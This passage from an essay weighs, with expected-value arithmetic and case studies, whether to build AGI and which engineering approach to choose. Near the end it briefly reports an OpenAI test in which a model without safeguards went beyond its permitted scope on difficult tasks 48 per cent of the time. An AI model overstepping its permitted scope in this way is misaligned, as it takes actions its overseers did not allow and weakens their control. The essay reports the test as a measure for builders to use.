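An argument doesn't have to be certain to matter, though. If a builder whose estimate is 5 per cent becomes half convinced that AGI is impossible, her estimate falls to 2.5 per cent and she should still go ahead. She should stop once she is more than 60 per cent convinced, because her estimate then falls below the break-even point of 2 per cent (0.4 × 5 per cent). With a smaller prize or a more expensive project, a much weaker argument would be enough reason to stop.

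### Partial results and cheap trials

A project that fails to produce AGI can still be worth something, which the calculation so far has ignored. Pennachin and Goertzel reported that none of the approaches in their book had come close to AGI, but several had proved useful in specialised areas. Soar, a system that Newell hoped would lead to a unified theory of thinking, became a tool for studying narrower questions in psychology. Cyc, an attempt to write down all human common sense in logical form, produced a useful database. Even Landgrebe and Smith accept in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that a language model can be a good partial model of a complex system, for example by producing mostly correct grammar.

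If a failed project leaves behind results worth 0.4 on average, building pays when

50p + 0.4 × (1 − p) > 1,

which lowers the threshold from 2 per cent to about 1.2. If the by-products are worth more than 1, building pays even if AGI is impossible. But the builder should compare these with what she could have made by aiming at useful tools from the start, which would often be more. Pennachin and Goertzel also warn that the best way to build one ability by itself is often very different from the best way to build it into a general system. A by-product can therefore be profitable without bringing AGI any closer.

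A cheap trial often helps a builder more than a debate. Suppose that the first tenth of the work, at a cost of 0.1, shows whether the basic idea is any good. The trial fails 60 per cent of the time, and a project that fails it would never have succeeded. The builder always spends the 0.1 but spends the other 0.9 only 40 per cent of the time, so her expected cost is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.46. Her expected gain rises from 1.5 to 2.04, an improvement of 0.54, which is more than twice the gain from the debate. The trial adds no expense, because she would have had to do that work anyway.

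Trials can be wrong too. If this one still failed 60 per cent of the time but wrongly rejected one in five of the projects that would have succeeded, she would lose 0.5 on average and almost all of the benefit would disappear. A young method can easily fail a trial that a mature version would pass, as the early neural networks did. The opposite mistake is to choose a trial that the project is sure to pass, which doesn't show whether the project will succeed, just as climbing a tree doesn't show whether someone can reach the Moon.

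### A large enough prize would justify anything

If V is large enough, almost any chance of success exceeds the threshold. An inventor who says that his machine would be worth 10^15 times its cost needs only a one in 10^15 chance of success, and nobody can show that his chance is lower than that. The same reasoning would justify funding perpetual motion machines, since unlimited free energy would be worth an enormous amount.

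One reply is that a builder has a limited budget, so if two projects both promise an enormous prize, she should choose the one more likely to succeed. She therefore still needs evidence about the chances. Nobody can estimate well enough to tell one chance in a million from one in a billion, so a threshold that low gives her no guidance.

A rule that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956 goes further. In the gamble with two averages described earlier, most players lost money although the average gain was positive. Building at 5 per cent has the same feature, because a person who stakes everything on it is ruined 19 times out of 20. Kelly worked out what fraction of their wealth a gambler should stake, if they can make many such bets and want their wealth to grow as fast as possible:

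f = p − (1 − p)/b,

where b is the net gain on each unit staked. With p = 0.05 and b = 49, f is about 3 per cent. As the prize grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so f never exceeds p. However much the inventor promises, someone with a billion dollars and one chance in 10^15 should give him at most a ten-thousandth of a cent.

Kelly's rule applies to a long series of bets in which the bettor can choose any stake, while an AGI project may be a single bet with a large minimum stake. It is still sensible to accept the rule's limit that a bigger promised payoff can't make up for a negligible chance of success. The example of the human brain and the steady progress of AI are reasons to take the chance of AGI seriously, but they don't show that the chance is above 2 per cent.

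### A sound proof would save the whole cost

Landgrebe and Smith describe AGI as mathematically impossible. If they are right, all spending on AGI is wasted, apart from the by-products. Debating the question also costs far less than building AGI. Suppose a project would cost $100 billion and a year of hard work has a 1 per cent chance of producing a sound proof of impossibility. The expected saving is $1 billion, while employing a thousand mathematicians and philosophers for the year at $200,000 each would cost $200 million.

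This is a strong argument for funding the debate but a much weaker one for waiting until it is settled. People about to spend such sums have little excuse for ignoring the debate, but a builder can run her cheap trials while the mathematicians work. A proof that arrives after the first tenth of the project still saves the cost of the other nine tenths. She also doesn't know when to expect an answer. The philosophical argument has gone on since Turing's time, and each supposed proof so far has depended on an assumption that a builder can drop.

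Theory can save money even without proving AGI impossible. In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel report that AGI researchers believe in working on the problem now rather than postponing it. But Wang and Goertzel also say that a mistake in the underlying theory eventually shows up in the project, and that a technical fix can rarely correct it. Pennachin and Goertzel think Japan's Fifth Generation project, for example, failed because it was pure engineering with no theory of the mind behind it.

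Deutsch would go further and have the philosophy come first. Developers succeeded in improving language models without an agreed theory of intelligence, which counts against making that a rule, but it doesn't show that the next step can also be taken without one. A builder has good reason to spend some of her budget on asking whether her basic idea is wrong. That question is more useful to her than whether every possible idea is wrong.

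### Nobody can engineer an undefined goal

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that AGI has no specification. A bridge engineer knows what load the bridge has to carry, but AGI is supposed to do everything, for everyone, under any conditions, so nobody can properly test whether it works or is safe. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that the term makes researchers seem to agree on a goal when they don't, and recommended more specific aims.

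This objection undermines the calculation as well as the project, because a 5 per cent chance of success means nothing until someone defines success. Without a definition, a promoter can easily inflate a project's value by mixing figures from two standards. Suppose that a project costs 1 and has a 50 per cent chance of meeting an easy standard, worth 0.6, and a 1 per cent chance of meeting a hard one, worth 50. Its expected value is about 0.8, which is less than its cost. But a promoter who multiplies the chance of meeting the easy standard by the value of meeting the hard one gets 0.5 × 50 = 25, so the project appears to be worth 25 times its cost.

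The remedy is to choose a standard and use it for both numbers. Turing chose a standard when he replaced a vague question with a game. Wang similarly says that many researchers regard intelligence as a matter of degree, so the useful question is how to measure it, not whether AGI is possible. Alpcan and colleagues offer a more modest aim, "more than what we have now". A builder can work towards any of these without first settling what intelligence is.

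But a definition chosen for the project doesn't fully answer Gebru and Torres's point about safety. A company can test a machine on a thousand chosen tasks and then sell it for any purpose, and some customers will use it in ways the company never tested. The company could restrict the machine to the tested uses, but it would then be selling something less general than it set out to build.

### Other people bear some of the costs

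The builder's calculation includes only her own losses and gains. Mind Matters quotes a technology writer's complaint that belief in AGI is used to justify enormous spending on power plants and data centres. In the polemical blog post *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) describes growing resistance to data centres among nearby communities. Ticong, in *Billions of Dollars Wasted?*, warns that if bets on AGI fail, workers could lose their jobs and distrust could make it harder to fund other technology.

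Suppose that outsiders bear losses of 2. The builder still expects to gain 1.5, so she has a good reason to build, but the total for everyone is 0.05 × 50 − 1 − 2 = −0.5, which gives everyone else a good reason to object. Outsiders may also benefit, such as from better medicines, and a fair total would include that. In either case she is badly placed to judge the matter alone, because she would receive the prize while other people bear some of the losses. Making AI companies pay the full cost of the power lines they need, for example, would bring her calculation closer to everyone else's.

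Money and talent that go into AGI can't go into anything else. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, Marcus argues that the industry should concentrate on specialised tools. He cites an MIT study in which 95 per cent of the companies that piloted AI found little or no return. That is discouraging for anyone who counts on quick by-products from AGI research. But the study measures how well companies use current tools, and showing that specialised tools would have done better would require comparing the two.

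Work on AGI and work on specialised tools also overlap. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks that the term AGI arbitrarily separated researchers doing meaningful work from everyone else, although narrow goals such as playing games later helped advance machine intelligence. If she is right, some of the money that Marcus would move to specialised tools would also help AGI.

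Hype is harder to defend, because the case for building without an answer depends on admitting that the answer is unknown. A builder who tells investors that AGI is certain, or tells a town that it must accept a data centre because AGI is coming, is asking other people to accept the idea, not just pursuing it herself. They can't judge whether a 5 per cent chance of AGI is good enough for them if she has told them it is certain.

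### Whether to build it at all

Wang's fourth question was whether people should build AGI even if they know how. The people who called in 2026 for slower development raised a similar question, and their worry gets more serious as AGI gets more feasible.

So far V has stood for a benefit. Suppose instead that success turns out well 90 per cent of the time, for a gain of 50, and badly 10 per cent of the time, for a loss of L. The average value of success is then

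0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × L = 45 − 0.1L.

If L is 100, success is still worth 35 on average, but if L is 1,000, it is worth −55. In the second case, including the cost of 1, the builder expects to lose 3.75 if the chance of success is 5 per cent and 28.5 if it is 50 per cent. Evidence that AGI is feasible, which would normally encourage her, is then a reason to stop. She therefore needs to know whether the average value of success is positive before she can tell whether such evidence favours building. Much of the loss would also fall on people who had no say in the decision.

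Wang reports that most AGI researchers think progress will benefit humanity. They have discussed the dangers from the start, and the 2006 workshop ended with a panel on how to ensure responsible AGI. He accepts that crucial problems remain unsolved, but thinks finding the answers requires faster research. He has a point, because a machine's faults are hard to find before it is built. But faster research also brings powerful machines sooner and leaves less time to correct their faults, so the argument works best for research on the faults themselves.

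Some people treat doubts about feasibility as a reason to ignore the danger. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who thinks it is futile to study AGI safety seriously without understanding AGI. In response, the survey argues that useful technical research is possible now. Alpcan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no need to panic because AGI research hadn't reached the starting line. That reassurance depended on how advanced machines were at the time.

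A builder who justifies her project by a 5 per cent chance of success can't use that excuse, because she would be treating the chance as zero when someone asks about safety. She has to weigh the dangers of success at the same odds as the prize, and include the cost of reducing them in C.

Landgrebe and Smith dismiss the fear of machines destroying humanity as hyperbole because they think such machines can't exist. But they also complain that code written by language models often contains errors and takes too little account of the system around it. They cite outages at Amazon in March 2026 as an example of the consequences. If they are right about AGI, a builder need not fear superintelligence, but the code she releases can still bring down a service that people depend on.

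## Choosing an engineering approach under doubt

A builder who decides to go ahead still has to choose a method. The impossibility arguments can help her even if they fail to rule out AGI, because each one describes a kind of machine that wouldn't work. The Ingenia theorem, for example, is about a learner that must handle any distribution of data, so she can check what a proposed learner assumes about human behaviour and avoid one that assumes nothing.

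Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson, in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, draw a similar lesson from the limits of algorithms. Computer scientists usually expect a program to treat the same problem the same way each time. A person may treat it differently tomorrow because she has learned something or is in a hurry. They see this as a reason to change the method, not to deny that AGI is possible. They want systems that choose each small step as they go, based on their experience and the situation. They add that the theory of computability can't usefully describe such a system. That claim goes too far, because the system is still running a program, but the design advice doesn't depend on that claim.

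### Scaled language models

Developers first train a large network to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Developers hope that with enough tasks the model will learn methods that also work on tasks it has never practised. OpenAI attributes its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, partly to heavy investment in both stages.

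OpenAI released a successor on 17 November 2026 and describes it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as its model for the hardest projects. It scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026).

OpenAI measured GPT-6.2 Astra's reliability by giving it five attempts at each question about real spreadsheets and reports. It answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, it would have answered about 91 per cent correctly on each attempt, since 0.91^5 is about 0.62. OpenAI also says the model passed a set of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2. That ratio doesn't show how often a lawyer could rely on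 the work, though it sounds encouraging after the zeros in law on GDPx.

The main weakness of these models is that they learn little after their release. Hassabis said in February that they are "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer: *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). He also wants them to plan over longer periods. Retraining a model on new material isn't a simple fix, because a neural network that learns a new task can get worse at old ones. Most respondents to the AAAI survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce AGI.

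### Learned world models

A world model predicts what will happen next, including the results of the machine's own actions, so the machine can test actions in the model before taking them. LeCun prefers this technique to language models. His version predicts a summary of the scene and leaves out details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

An encoder E turns a picture x into a list of numbers E(x). A predictor P then forecasts the next list from the present one and an action a. Training reduces the error

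‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²,

where y is the picture that actually followed. There is a trap here. An encoder that gave the same numbers for every picture would bring the error to zero and be useless, so developers have to add something to the training that prevents this.

The best-known example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. Meta trained it on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of many possible movements, carries out the first step of the best plan, then takes a new camera image and replans. Meta reported that it succeeded 65 to 80 per cent of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new surroundings.

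That result is modest by the standard of AGI. Knowing how a cup moves does little to help a system complete a tax return, and nobody has yet shown that abstract reasoning can develop from this kind of physical understanding.

### Program synthesis and neuro-symbolic systems

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, argued for another method, program synthesis, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. He described a neural network as a big curve fitted to data, which needs many examples and works only on cases close to them. Program synthesis searches through combinations of simple operations for a program that fits the examples. It can find a general rule from one or two examples, but the number of possible programs grows enormously.

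With 50 operations to choose from, there are about 10^17 possible ten-step programs. Chollet proposes having a neural network suggest which operations to try. If it suggested five at each step, only about ten million programs would remain. But if those five included the right operation 90 per cent of the time, the right program would be among the ten million only about 35 per cent of the time.

Systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols are called neuro-symbolic. Alpcan and colleagues also favoured combining the two, because they thought a purely symbolic system relies too much on context that people supply, while a neural network stores its knowledge in a form people can't read.

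In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far a program can get without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns one into the other. AlexNot looks for the shortest program that accounts for the examples. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles, taking 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard.

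The largest commercial models do far better on these puzzles but cost far more. AlexNot still scored well for a system that most researchers would have expected to fail completely. The paper is self-published, so other people still need to check it.

*Solution Summary* describes a competitor's less successful system from the 2025 contest, in which a neural network guided the search and kept learning during the test. It did better than search alone for the same number of attempts, but it solved none of the private puzzles. The competitor's best score came from a neural method that predicts the answer directly and also trains on each new puzzle.

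Chollet has since founded a company, Ndea, to combine the two techniques (The Decoder, *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*). University researchers are working on the combination too. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) proposes a solver whose programs describe what happens to the objects in a grid.

### Cognitive architectures

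A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, including its memory, learning and reasoning. ACT-R, for example, stores knowledge of how to do things as rules. When several rules fit the situation, the system estimates the benefits and drawbacks of each and applies the best one.

Wang describes three strategies for building a complete system:

- **Hybrid:** build the separate abilities first, with whatever technique suits each, and then connect them. The difficulty is making the techniques compatible.
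- **Integrated:** design the architecture first and then build modules to fit it. The designer has to decide where one mental function ends and another begins, and how they should work together.
- **Unified:** start from a small core that uses a single technique and extend it step by step. The core technique has to be versatile enough to support everything else.

Wang's NARS follows the unified strategy. Pennachin and Goertzel found that simply connecting modules doesn't work. While building their system Novamente, they had to partly reinvent most of the ideas they borrowed before the ideas would fit together.

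AERA, which Thórisson helped to develop, starts from a small "seed" of code and builds many small models of cause and effect from experience. In the early 2010s its developers reported that, after watching two people hold a mock television interview about recycling for about 20 hours, it could play either part. That is impressively little data, but the conversation was very limited and the result is more than ten years old. Wang still listed the project as active in February 2026.

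Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, defend cognitive architectures but admit that none has shown enough commercial promise for companies to adopt it widely. They blame designs that are too modular and inefficient, and the lack of a deep theory of learning.

### Brain emulation

Someone who wants to emulate a brain cuts it into very thin slices, photographs them with an electron microscope, traces the neurons and their connections, and simulates the resulting network. This approach is attractive because she might not need to understand intelligence to copy something that has it.

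In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fruit fly's brain using a map of its connections and a very simple model of each neuron. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. A fly has about 140,000 neurons, and a person has roughly 600,000 times as many.

Size isn't the only obstacle. Researchers published a nearly complete map of the 302 neurons of a small roundworm in 1986, and nobody can yet reproduce everything the worm does. The map showed which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect each other or how those effects change as the worm learns.

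### What each approach has to overcome

The arguments against AGI are a bigger problem for some of these approaches than for others. For each approach, the table gives the most relevant argument and the premise that a builder would have to make false.

| Approach | Argument | Premise to break |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | A fixed amount of work per step can't solve every problem (Sikka and Sikka) | The model works alone for a fixed number of steps |
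| Language models | The world keeps departing from the training data (Landgrebe and Smith) | Learning ends when training ends |
| World models | Nobody can model a complex system (Landgrebe and Smith) | Acting well requires accurate long-range forecasts |
| Program synthesis | Possibilities multiply too fast to search (Lighthill) | The search has little guidance |
| Cognitive architectures | Nobody can list every fact that might matter (Dreyfus) | The designers have to supply the knowledge |
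| Brain emulation | Nobody can measure a brain's exact state (Landgrebe and Smith) | Fine physical detail matters for thinking |
| Any system that learns from people | Learning human behaviour is intractable (van Rooij and colleagues) | The method must work whatever the data are like |

The first premise no longer holds because developers now let models reason for longer and use a computer. They have made less progress with the second. A model can take notes during a task, as Astra did in the ARC games, but this falls far short of learning on the job for years. V-JEPA 2 avoids long forecasts by replanning after each step, which works for moving a cup but may not for running a company.

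A builder can use the table to find a small first experiment. If she prefers program synthesis, she should test early whether her network's suggestions keep the search manageable on longer programs, because nothing else she builds will help if they don't.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year project to build a new generation of computers that would reason with facts and rules instead of mainly doing arithmetic. The planners hoped they would eventually translate languages, understand speech and pictures, and give expert advice. They wanted hardware that could make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second. An inference is a single step, such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because all men are.

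By 1992 the project had spent roughly $400 million. Its engineers had built several parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, and reached the lower part of the target range. They had also written an operating system and a programming language for the machines. But the computers couldn't converse or see the way the planners had hoped, and few companies wanted them.

Pennachin and Goertzel blame the failure on the lack of a theory of mind. They think other researchers should have looked for a sound theory first, instead of concluding that nobody should try to build a complete intelligence.

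There are at least three other explanations:

- Companies that made ordinary processors sold them in huge numbers and improved them quickly, so the special machines soon lost their advantage.
- The engineers bet on logic programming. In Prolog, the best-known language of this kind, the computer goes back and tries another option when one fails. To make programs easier to run in parallel, the project's language committed to the first suitable option, so programmers had to write much of the searching themselves.
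- Outsiders expected too much. Some of the project's leaders said its main aim was parallel computing, and by that standard it did fairly well.

The lack of a theory can't be the whole explanation. Newell based Soar on a theory of mind, and it didn't lead to AGI either. The developers of language models got much further without an agreed theory. Competition from ordinary processors explains why the machines sold badly, but faster machines running the same software wouldn't have understood speech.

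Relying on logic looks like the more basic mistake, because Dreyfus had warned in 1965 that explicit rules would handle ambiguity and context poorly. Pennachin and Goertzel could fairly reply that a good theory of mind would also have exposed that problem. But the planners could also have found it without a theory, by testing their methods on a small sample of ordinary speech before designing the hardware.

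### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks theories of how the mind works have usually hindered AI research. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the most effective methods in 70 years of AI research have been general ones that use more and more computing power.

In Sutton's examples, researchers build in their own knowledge, which helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off and a simpler method with far more computing overtakes their work. In chess, Deep Blue won by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. In the 1970s, statistical methods of speech recognition beat systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Much the same happened later in Go and computer vision. Sutton concludes that people should build in only methods of search and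 learning, and let the machine find the rest.

Suppose expert knowledge helps a system as much as ten times the computing power would. At the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, a rival that relies on computing power alone can catch up in less than two years, unless the first system can also make good use of the extra power.

Sutton's history is persuasive, but most of his examples are tasks with a clear score, such as winning a game or recognising a word. They are weaker evidence about work that is hard to score. He also expects computing to keep getting cheaper, which Dettmers doubts. And every learner needs some built-in assumptions, as the No Free Lunch theorems show. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks use convolution, which looks for the same pattern in every part of a picture. This builds in human knowledge about pictures, though of a very general kind.

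Sutton's bitter lesson also supports language models less clearly than people often assume. He recommends methods based on search and learning, which include program synthesis, a form of search, and world models, which learn. He wants machines that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. His argument is strongest against cognitive architectures whose designers write most of the knowledge by hand.

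### Complaints that language models crowd out better ideas

On the podcast, Chollet called language models an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI and said OpenAI had probably delayed AGI by five to ten years. He said this was because leading companies had stopped publishing their research and excitement about language models was drawing money and people away from everything else. He said progress had been faster around 2015, with perhaps a thousandth as many researchers, because they were exploring more directions.

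Peter Voss, who helped coin the term AGI, and Jovanović argue that academics' need for publications and companies' need for impressive demonstrations lead both to work on raising scores in existing tests. Developers under pressure for quick results tend to work out the solution themselves and program it in, when they should be building a system that can solve problems. Voss and Jovanović call this the "Narrow AI Trap". They do think language models could help supply an AGI with general knowledge.

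Chollet has his own company and Voss runs one that develops a cognitive architecture, so both men have an interest in the matter, though that doesn't make them wrong. Events have weakened Chollet's case. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when ARC-AGI-3 came out in 2026, he said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. GPT-6 Astra brought such an improvement within six months, in a run that ARC Prize says cost $26,000.

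Chollet could reply that today's models succeed because they reason at length before they act, which is a kind of search, and he had said that search was the missing part. But the companies found it while working on language models, so that work hardly led them away from general intelligence.

Voss and Jovanović make a better point about testing. They expect an early AGI to do very badly on existing benchmarks, much as a clever toddler would fail a bar exam. If they are right, a funder who looks only at today's scores will reject a good idea too soon. But a bad idea also scores badly, so anyone who asks for patience should say what other result would show that the method is working.

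### Why a field should spread its bets

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community may do better if some of its members work on the less promising method. If everyone works on the method that looks best, nobody is pursuing the alternatives that could show it was the wrong choice.

Suppose a field has ten teams and two methods. Method A is sound with a chance of 0.6, and method B, independently, with a chance of 0.3. If a method is sound, each team that works on it has a 30 per cent chance of success, so n teams succeed with a chance of 1 − 0.7^n. If all ten work on A, the chance that somebody succeeds is

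0.6 × (1 − 0.7^10) = 0.58.

If seven work on A and three on B, A succeeds with a chance of 0.6 × (1 − 0.7^7) = 0.55 and B with a chance of 0.3 × (1 − 0.7^3) = 0.20. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.55) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64.

Moving three teams from method A to the worse method raises the field's chance of success from 58 to 64 per cent, and no other split does better. Those three teams added little to A because, if A is sound, the other seven will probably find the answer anyway.

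Kitcher also pointed out that scientists who want credit for themselves may spread out across approaches without anyone telling them to. If all ten teams work on A, each has a 5.8 per cent chance of being first. A team that moves to B alone has a 9 per cent chance of success. Even if it loses the race half the time when A also succeeds, it comes first about 6.4 per cent of the time. The incentives that Voss and Jovanović describe discourage such moves, since investors and journals may reward a small improvement to A more reliably than an attempt at B, which is less likely to succeed.

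Splitting teams between two methods helps only if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose B can be sound only if A is, perhaps because both need the same cheap chips. With seven teams on A and three on B, the chance of success is then about 57 per cent, slightly worse than with all ten on A. Funding three companies that train similar language models on similar text therefore adds little diversification. A funder would do better to combine approaches that depend on different premises being false, such as language models and program synthesis.

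Some methods also work only above a minimum scale. Three small teams can make progress on program synthesis with ordinary computers, but they can't train a leading language model. A builder with few resources may therefore contribute more by choosing a neglected method, even if she thinks it is less likely to succeed.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have spent years on a project can nearly always find a reason to continue. A builder should therefore write down her tests and the results that would make her stop before she starts. Suppose she has $10 million for program synthesis guided by a neural network. She could divide the work into three stages:

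1. She spends $1 million on a first version. Outsiders then write 100 new puzzles, which she hasn't seen. She continues only if the system solves at least 20.
2. She spends $3 million on improving the search and giving it ten times the computing power. She runs the old and new versions on another 100 new puzzles, and continues only if the new one solves at least 15 more.
3. She spends $6 million on moving from puzzles to repairing small computer programs, without writing new operations by hand. She looks for more money only if the system repairs as many as a language model that costs the same to run.

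The first test has a low pass mark because the method is new. The second checks whether the method benefits from computing power, as Sutton would require, and the third guards against the trap that Voss and Jovanović describe. If she expects half of such projects to pass the first test and half of those to pass the second, her expected spending in millions of dollars is 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.

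A test with more puzzles distinguishes good systems from poor ones more reliably. Consider a poor system that would solve 10 per cent of such puzzles in the long run and a good one that would solve 30 per cent. With 100 puzzles and a pass mark of 20, the poor system would pass about 0.2 per cent of the time and the good one would fail about 1 per cent of the time. With 20 puzzles and a pass mark of four, those figures rise to 13 per cent and 11 per cent.

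She should also fix the number of attempts. If the poor system could take the 20-puzzle test five times, with new puzzles each time, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of passing at least once. Somebody whose job doesn't depend on the project should mark the tests.

The builder may also have reason to stop if a system is too capable. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The builder could run a similar test at every stage and, at the first violation, stop work until she understands the cause.

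If the project fails at the second stage, she has learned that this design doesn't improve enough with more computing, but she has learned little about the other approaches. She should publish the result and write down what would make the method worth trying again, such as a network whose suggestions include the right operation 99 per cent of the time instead of 90. The search would then keep the right ten-step program about 90 per cent of the time, up from 35.
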